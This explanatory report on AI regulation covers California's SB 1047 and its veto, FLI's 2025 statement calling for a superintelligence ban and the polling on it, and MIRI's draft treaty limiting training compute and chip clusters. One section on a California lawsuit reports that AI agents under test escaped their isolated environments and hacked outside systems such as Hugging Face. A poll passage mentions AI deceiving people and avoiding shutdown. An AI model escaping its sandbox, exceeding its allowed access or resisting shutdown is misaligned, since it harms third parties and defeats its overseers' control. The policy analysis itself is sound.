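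The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to the most expensive models. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, have a way to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed largely on its own, or similarly serious harm. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the state. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

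An earlier version was stronger in several ways. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that March.

| | March 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar expected performance | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million in training cost |
| Starting a training run | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, with safeguards in place |
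| Releasing a model | Forbidden at unreasonable risk | Forbidden at unreasonable risk |
| Who oversees developers | A new Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General | The Attorney General, with a small board to approve new definitions |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Civil penalties only |
| Fines | Up to 10% of development cost, then up to 30% | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
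| Audits | "As appropriate" | Every year, by an outside auditor |

The change to training runs matters most for the insufficiency argument. In March the bill came close to a halt, because a developer who could not rule out an unreasonable risk could not begin training. By August it banned only use and release, with exemptions for training and reasonable evaluation, so a developer could train and test a dangerous model as long as the other safeguards were in place.

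The new $100 million minimum would have weakened the law further each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, and with steady chip prices, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million two years later. The state could have lowered the compute threshold, but it could only adjust the $100 million minimum for inflation. The March version avoided this problem by also covering models that performed as well as the largest ones.

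But the legislature made the audit requirement stricter. The March version left developers to audit themselves where appropriate, while the later one required a yearly outside audit.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate passed it by 29 to 9. Its supporters presented it as modest. Wiener called it "a light touch, commonsense measure" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its duties as the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up most of the bill as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

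Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also thought it was too strict on large models used for basic tasks, and worried that it could hold back innovation. Because he wanted a law that was both broader and lighter, it is unclear from his message whether a stronger or a weaker bill would have satisfied him.

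### Was it too bold or too timid?

Nate Soares of MIRI had advised the people drafting the bill to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. A friend of his who helped write the bill thought the veto showed that this advice was "dead wrong". The friend believed that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law.

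Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, drew the opposite conclusion. He cited Senator Ted Cruz's warning that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance's claim that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took these remarks to mean that politicians saw the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry, perhaps for the benefit of its largest companies, rather than as an attempt to prevent extinction. He did not blame them. He thought that people who believed everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports, and that listeners notice this mismatch and become suspicious.

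Soares conceded that he and his friend had each seen the veto as support for what they already believed, so it could not settle which of them was right. As other evidence, he described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to say what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he himself worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

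Soares and Yudkowsky were also collecting endorsements for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which bluntly argues for a halt. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. The endorsements surprised the friend, who still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better when they were drafting SB 1047.

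The endorsements are good evidence that respectable people will take the subject seriously, but weaker evidence of how legislators would vote. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so publicly. Praising an argument is also much easier than voting for a law that would shut down an industry.

Soares's reading of SB 1047 also has problems. He describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which leaves out the shutdown capability, the outside audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. And Cruz and Vance had no vote on a California bill. California's legislators passed it by about three to one, so the mild message worked on most of the people it had to persuade. It did not persuade the governor, whose reasons are unclear.

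A commenter on the essay asked who would have changed sides for a stronger bill. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would presumably have fought a stricter one harder. The commenter also thought politicians in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable, not because anyone had found better words. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, openly aimed at preventing extinction, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He credited some of the change in Washington to people who had spoken bluntly there, and said congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023.

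Soares also recalled telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he said hindsight might have altered his memory. If he remembered correctly, he and his friend were partly arguing from different goals, since his friend wanted a law and Soares wanted people to understand the danger, even if that made the law less likely to pass.

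Other commenters objected to the way Soares wanted people to talk. One warned that if you treat a disputed claim as obvious, listeners may feel that you think they are stupid. Another agreed that people should state their concerns without embarrassment, but pointed out that they could say the risk is real and society should do more about it, without saying that everyone will die. One commenter, arguing as someone who puts the chance of catastrophe nearer 25% than 90%, feared that a coalition to stop AI could make many possible futures worse. Soares advised people to say what they believe, but many people who work on AI risk do not share his beliefs. If everyone who worries about AI spoke frankly, many would still ask for safeguards rather than a halt.

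Later state laws support the friend's view more than Soares's. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed the milder SB 53 a year later, much as the friend would have predicted. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls SB 53 the first American law regulating developers of frontier models. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The California outcome also fits MIRI's complaint that only weak measures get through.

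The fight over SB 1047 may have helped public debate. Newsom wrote in his veto that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and a co-sponsor quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office said it had inspired a national movement. Unlike the co-sponsor, Newsom had no obvious interest in saying this, so his remark counts against Soares's view that the bill's effect on public debate was somewhere between neutral and quite bad.

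### Do strong demands help or hurt weaker ones?

Many people who favour incremental regulation have the opposite fear, that calls for a worldwide ban will make every AI safety proposal look extreme or use up the attention and money that a modest bill needs. Supporters of a halt can answer that an audit requirement looks reasonable next to a ban. Sociologists studying other movements call both possibilities radical flank effects.

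Some evidence supports the optimistic version. Herbert Haines (1984) found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose as other parts of the movement became more militant. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments about animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

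However, the effect in those experiments came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda. MIRI and FLI have a radical agenda but use conventional tactics, including books, open letters and meetings with lawmakers. The best experimental evidence for a helpful radical flank therefore gives them little reason to expect the same effect.

The fear of crowding out has little support either. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. California also passed SB 53 more than two years after Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in TIME, so his demand did not prevent the weaker law, though nobody can say whether it made the law easier to pass.

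Warning about extinction may be a poor way to get the public to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, published a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 on a scale where environmental harm scored 100. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build a mass movement for a halt, but it matters less for Soares's advice, which was mainly about talking to politicians. They may have an hour for a briefing and staff to check the arguments afterwards.

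MIRI is more convincing when it says that legislatures weaken strong proposals. SB 1047 lost its limit on training runs within five months. But weakening does more damage to a halt than to ordinary regulation. A reporting law that loses half its requirements still produces reports, while a halt that exempts military projects leaves a way to build superintelligence and may achieve very little. MIRI answers that only legislators who understood the danger would pass such a law. That is a demanding condition, because every legislator in the majority would need to understand the danger that well or be willing to follow those who did.

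### What smaller steps could build

The best argument for incremental regulation is that it creates much of what a halt would need. An international agreement would require inspectors who understand training runs, legal definitions that hold up in court, a way to report accidents, and protection for employees who reveal cheating. Governments that start on these only after agreeing to a halt will lose time when delay is most harmful.

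SB 1047 would have provided early versions of several of them. It defined training compute, protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to find out whether large customers meant to train a powerful model. Its limits were far too loose for MIRI's purposes. The cloud rule applied to clusters equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while MIRI's draft agreement would monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16. But lowering a limit in an existing law is easier than writing a new law, hiring staff and defending the law in court.

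Nuclear arms control developed step by step. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, more than a decade before the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force. That treaty could assign inspections to an existing agency, but AI has no such agency. This history is a strong precedent for small steps, though MIRI could reply that the world may not have another decade.

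A California lawsuit is an early test of what state oversight can do. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environments and hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent this. By the end of August, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation. He served OpenAI with a subpoena a month later (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

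Bonta accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and of making deceptive claims about safety, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the company withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

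If the allegations are true, both sides can use them. Incrementalists can cite them as evidence that the details of a law matter. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see a developer's full safety protocol and its auditor's report on request. It would also have required developers to report a model acting on its own if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. A stronger reporting law might have given Bonta in July some of what he was still seeking in November.

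For MIRI, the same events show the limits of such laws. The agents escaped during testing, which SB 1047's ban on dangerous use exempted. The state acted after the damage and still had to rely on the company's account of what had happened. That may be good enough for an accident that people can recover from, but it would be useless for the kind MIRI fears most. However, investigations of smaller accidents may convince governments that a larger one is possible, and MIRI's 2024 strategy allowed that early policy work could help in this way.

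Few advocates of a halt think smaller steps are worthless. Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could take immediately, such as locating AI chips, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, creating a federal team to assess new models, and having developers share information privately with officials. They also sketch how their agreement could be reached in stages, but call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The notes to the companion treaty, however, advise against starting with steps that leave AI research running, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become clearer in time. They still refer governments that prefer smaller steps to the MIRI team working on them.

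Soares also allows for this. In his essay, he imagines telling a senator exactly what he fears, then offering to work together wherever their interests overlap. A campaigner could follow that advice and still lobby for incident reports, while telling lawmakers that they will not be enough. This approach does harm only if the frankness loses votes that a modest bill needs. We can't tell from SB 1047 whether it does, because the bill's sponsors presented it as a light touch throughout.

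## What did the October 2025 statement ask for, and how much support does it have?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Most Americans tell pollsters they want something like this. But when one pollster asked about powerful AI in general and offered slowing down as an option, more people chose slowing down than stopping.

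FLI released the statement on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). FLI's own copy of the press release is now dated March 2026.

### One sentence, two conditions

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, and until there was also "strong public buy-in" for going ahead.

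The ban covers development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it kept the system in a laboratory. Companies could still build other AI. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed the statement as a call to forbid any step with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. He pointed out that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. The ban would restrict more development as AI gets closer to superintelligence.

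The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used more than one definition of superintelligence. The statement's preamble defines it as a system that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but FLI's press release requires only "most" of them. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not run a company might be legal under the first definition and illegal under the second.

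One signatory argued in a comment on Mowshowitz's post that the ban should also cover AGI, because anyone who had an AGI could get a superintelligence by adding hardware to make it think faster or by running many copies. Another reader replied that too few people agreed on that yet, and that the statement was meant to establish the simpler point that building superintelligence under current conditions would be bad.

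The condition about scientific consensus requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which depends on who builds it and how careful they are, as well as on having a good theory. They would also have to agree that people could control it, so a friendly system that nobody could switch off would not qualify. The ban would never end if controlling a superintelligence is impossible, as FLI's Anthony Aguirre had already said it might be.

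Public buy-in is a separate condition. Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, people could refuse it because they did not want to lose their jobs. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few did, but Stuart Russell, quoted in the press release, asks more of superintelligence because its own developers think there is a significant chance it will cause human extinction.

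FLI's statement leaves out nearly everything a law would need. It sets no threshold of computing power or ability at which a developer must stop, names no body to enforce the ban, and does not mention a treaty. It also has no test for consensus, so it is unclear whether 70% of scientists would be enough or whether researchers employed by AI companies would count. It does not specify whether the public means Americans or everyone on Earth. MIRI's draft agreement is one attempt to fill some of these gaps.

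### Who signed, and who did not

The signatories were unusually varied. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Prince Harry and Meghan. CAIS called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

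The scientists who signed included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories at launch and eight by the end of the month. According to its newsletter, some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind apparently did not sign. FLI did not name them when it announced the statement, and it would hardly have left them out if they had signed. It also did not name Elon Musk or Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Mowshowitz thought it would be interesting to ask everyone who signed it whether they would reaffirm even that. The new statement was harder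 for a lab leader to sign, because it called for a ban on what several AI companies say they are trying to build.

The number of signatures rose quickly, then slowed sharply. The statement had more than 700 or 800 at launch, according to news reports, and over 15,000 by that evening. CAIS soon reported more than 50,000, and the total was almost 65,000 by the end of October. On 26 July 2026 it was 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. FLI therefore gained about 6,400 signatures in nine months, and many of those may have come from Ekō. Polls are a better guide to public opinion than the total, which mostly reflects how much attention the launch received.

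### FLI's poll

The firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey that FLI released with the statement. It questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The full results are in the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers thought such systems could arrive within months or even weeks after AI matched human experts. The description briefly mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

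Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever (30%) or until it was proven safe and controllable (about 34%). The second position is similar to the institute's own. Both groups would presumably support a ban today, but the people who answered "never" would make it hard to get public buy-in for developing it later.

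Max Tegmark, FLI's president, made a stronger claim in the press release, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He got this number by subtracting the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The other 95% may not want a race, but they include people who did not ask for a ban: about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes, 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, and a few who were unsure.

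Many respondents do not seem to have had a firm policy in mind. In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe, so at least 37% supported both.

People who knew more about AI were more cautious, at least by the poll's measure. Of those who scored highly on a test of what AI can already do, 72% wanted no superhuman AI or none until it was proven safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But people earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the test partly measured whether they had heard about worrying AI behavior. People who worked in AI were much less cautious, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

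### What other polls found

Three polls from September 2026 asked about stopping some kind of AI. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described the Sanders–Casar bill to likely voters (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Bryson Gillette asked voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for the pace of AI development (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

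| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until proven safe |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence for good? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
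| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Adults | What should US companies do about the pace of AI? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Quinnipiac's 30% came from a question about "powerful AI systems" in general. Someone could want to slow those down and still want superintelligence banned, which is all FLI's statement calls for. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. These polls are better evidence against public support for a halt on all frontier AI than against support for a ban on superintelligence.

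The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so anyone who liked only one had to accept or reject both. Still, 63% of Republicans supported a proposal from two left-wing lawmakers. The drop from 64% to 58% between Bryson Gillette's two polls is not good evidence of falling support, because the firm surveyed different groups and asked different questions.

Unease about AI is widespread, whatever people want done about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a 2026 Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% thought it was too fast. News about AI agents escaping human control may have raised the September numbers, and some of that support could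 fade.

### Does support survive costs and China?

Most poll respondents support AI safety rules even when told the rules could slow development. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In a 2025 Gallup survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 80% of respondents, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory standards to deregulation.

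But delay is a small sacrifice, and standards are a much milder policy than a ban. Asking people to give up something they want would be a harder test of their support. In FLI's own poll, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58% thought the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Some of them might oppose a ban if they thought it would deprive them of a cure.

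Polls give mixed evidence on how much the public values competing with China and other countries on AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. In FLI's poll, however, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

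These answers are compatible, since people can want to beat China and still want to be careful. Respondents were never asked to choose between a ban that China refused to join and no ban, which is the choice opponents of a halt expect the United States to face. Support could be much lower if voters came to see it that way. All these polls are also American, and the success of a halt would depend on other countries too.

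### Could anyone turn it into a law?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement silly and counterproductive when it came out. He later debated Tegmark in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast published by Liron Shapira. Ball objected mainly that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover useful systems too. He imagined an AI that had solved most open problems in mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous.

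Tegmark answered that the law would not have to define superintelligence. Like Aguirre, he compared AI to medicines, pointing out that drug regulators do not need a list of every possible birth defect. To get approval, an AI company would have to show that its system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government.

Ball reasonably replied that this was a licensing system rather than a ban. A drug regulator can approve a medicine without broad scientific consensus or public support, so Tegmark was defending something weaker than the statement he had promoted. Russell had also played down the statement in the press release, calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

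The October statement's wording is loose enough to fit both licensing and a worldwide halt, so how far the campaign had turned depends on how the statement is read. As Tegmark and Russell read it, it is not very different from the licensing FLI was already asking for in February 2025. But Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, signed too, although he would have written a different statement.

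Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague. He argued that people agreed on the need for laws against child pornography before experts worked out the legal definitions, and that public demand creates the political will to do that work. According to Mowshowitz, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument. This is a good defence of signing the statement, but it does not show that anyone can write the law. Ball noted that restrictions on child labour, another of Tegmark's examples, are far easier to implement.

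### Would the ban prevent the research needed to lift it?

Ball also argued that nobody can find out by theory alone whether a superintelligence is safe. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of one and test it in a restricted setting, which the ban would forbid. If governments made an exception for one approved group, that group would have a monopoly on a very powerful technology. Ball told Alexander that the safety condition bothered him, and that he would have kept quiet about a statement saying "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the October statement, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

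Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thought developers could only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things. They would still need evidence that the risk was acceptable. Researchers could get some of it by studying weaker systems, which the statement allows, but they may not know whether the results hold for a much more capable system.

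If they don't hold, Ball is right that the ban could last indefinitely. But the only way to learn whether superintelligence is safe would then be to build it, which is the experiment the signatories want to prevent. Whether to run that experiment depends mostly on how dangerous it is. Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of humans losing control at over 90% if governments did not regulate. He cited calculations he had done with his students, in which one popular method of controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario they considered. This is a theoretical result about a single method, so it is weak support for such a high number.

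### Do the signatories want the same thing?

Ball suspected that many signatories had vaguer worries than Tegmark's, and Tegmark agreed that they had signed for many different reasons. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon feared that American workers would end up living on handouts. Some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, or objected to technologists building what sounded like a rival god.

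The signatories also disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. In the press release, Bengio described what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". They can support the same ban for now, though a breakthrough in alignment might satisfy Bengio but not Moore or Bannon.

Ball feared that a regulator would take on all these worries. He would not be very concerned if nine judges voted only on whether a new model might take over the world, because he expected them to clear it unanimously. But he thought a panel that included unions and other interest groups might block a beneficial model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that their AI will not overthrow the US government. That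 requirement would address Mullen's worry but not Bannon's concern about workers.

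## What would MIRI's proposed agreement require?

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would ban large AI training runs, put nearly all AI chips under inspection and outlaw research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. They would press other countries to follow the same rules, and as a last resort could sabotage or bomb a project that broke them. The limits on large data centres look practical, but the limits on research are much harder to check, and without them the other limits could stop working within a few years.

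Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Its central claim, as quoted by Scher and colleagues, is that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. The book calls for a strong international agreement against building superintelligence. Its website has a draft treaty, which the drafters offer only as an illustration because they are "not well-versed in international law".

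Four members of MIRI's technical governance team, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published a more detailed version on 18 November 2025. It has the same fifteen articles and most of the same numbers, but it gives the United States and China much more control. It also includes plans for finding chips and for reaching an agreement in stages.

### Who would be in charge

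An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, review training runs and classify research, and either country could veto its decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

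Scher and colleagues want a small council because the two countries lead in AI and a small group can change the rules quickly. Other countries would accept the same limits but have no automatic say in them. Taiwan is a difficult case because its political position is delicate and its company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips used for AI. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the main nuclear treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

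A serious weakness of the two-member council is that China and the United States could each block challenge inspections on their own territory. A country that suspected another of hiding a project could request such an inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the council approved unanimously. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has ever demanded one.

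The treaty on the book's website would avoid this problem by letting a majority of a larger council order inspections.

| | Treaty on the book's website | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision-makers | A 15-member council, with five permanent seats and ten elected ones | The United States and China |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority vote | Both must agree |
| Approving a medium-sized training run | Automatic after 30 days, unless the agency objects or asks for more time | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
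| Information about declared training runs | Stays with a new international agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Changing the main text | Any member country can block it | The council decides |

The treaty is fairer to smaller countries and stricter with the United States and China. That may make those two less willing to accept it, since either could lose a vote about its own military sites. In the November version, they would monitor each other mainly through their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it learned. Each would therefore depend less on the other's consent, but an agency that suspected a secret project might have no way to inspect it.

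### Which training runs would be legal

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

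The upper limit is far below the compute used to train frontier models. Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a smaller model that anyone can download and run, used about five times the limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using these models but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. For some time, the most capable models would probably be ones trained before the agreement, since new models would have to use much less compute.

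The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medicine, but the United States or China could veto them. Some of the permitted training runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a narrower definition than FLI's. The definition would hardly matter in most cases, because the other countries would assume that any developer who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to count the operations used in training, without proving what the finished model could have done. This largely answers Dean Ball's objection that nobody can write a workable legal definition of superintelligence. But it partly confirms his other fear, that a ban would cover useful systems, because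 the agreement would forbid training a new model like gpt-oss-120B.

The rules focus on training because it is much easier to detect than inference (running an existing model). Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. If inspectors missed a dangerous model during training, they would have to monitor very small clusters of chips to stop people from using it.

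### Why sixteen chips

The agreement would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. MIRI's *Summary*, a short May 2026 guide to the agreement, compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab, so some academics would have to move their chips.

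A short calculation shows what the limit would do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they reach half their maximum speed. Sixteen of them then perform:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that speed, they reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years.

The limit on chips in private clusters is meant to make prohibited training runs slow enough to catch. Someone with the largest legal private cluster could secretly do a training run that should have been monitored, but a prohibited run would take years. Finishing one within a few months would require at least a hundred chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

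The four-year figure assumes that H100s run more slowly than they can. They are about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, and the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. Scher and colleagues assume this faster speed, so they get 7.3 days and two years. The calculation also assumes that nobody combines several legal clusters. At the slower speed, ten of them working together with no loss of efficiency would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months.

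To prevent this, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they work together on a task, even in different buildings. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster and forbids research on training across scattered sites. These rules would make it harder to combine small clusters, but inspectors would still have to discover that the clusters' owners were cooperating.

The most important assumption is that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will not be much more capable than one trained with the same amount now. This has been false for as long as researchers have measured it, which is why the agreement would also restrict research.

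### Finding the chips and watching them

Scher and colleagues put particular effort into finding chips that people already own. A plan that tracked only new chips would cover a growing share of the world's computing power, but someone could still train a dangerous model on a hidden stock of old ones. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1,000 of these chips, 1% of the lower figure, and they ended up in one data centre, someone could use them to complete a prohibited training run in 12 days.

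The search would start with the largest clusters. The times below assume the faster, 8-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
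| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The agreement would require countries to declare every covered cluster within 120 days, but MIRI expects the search for the smallest ones to continue for two years. For all but the very largest clusters, the target date for finding them is about when a cluster of that size could finish its first prohibited training run.

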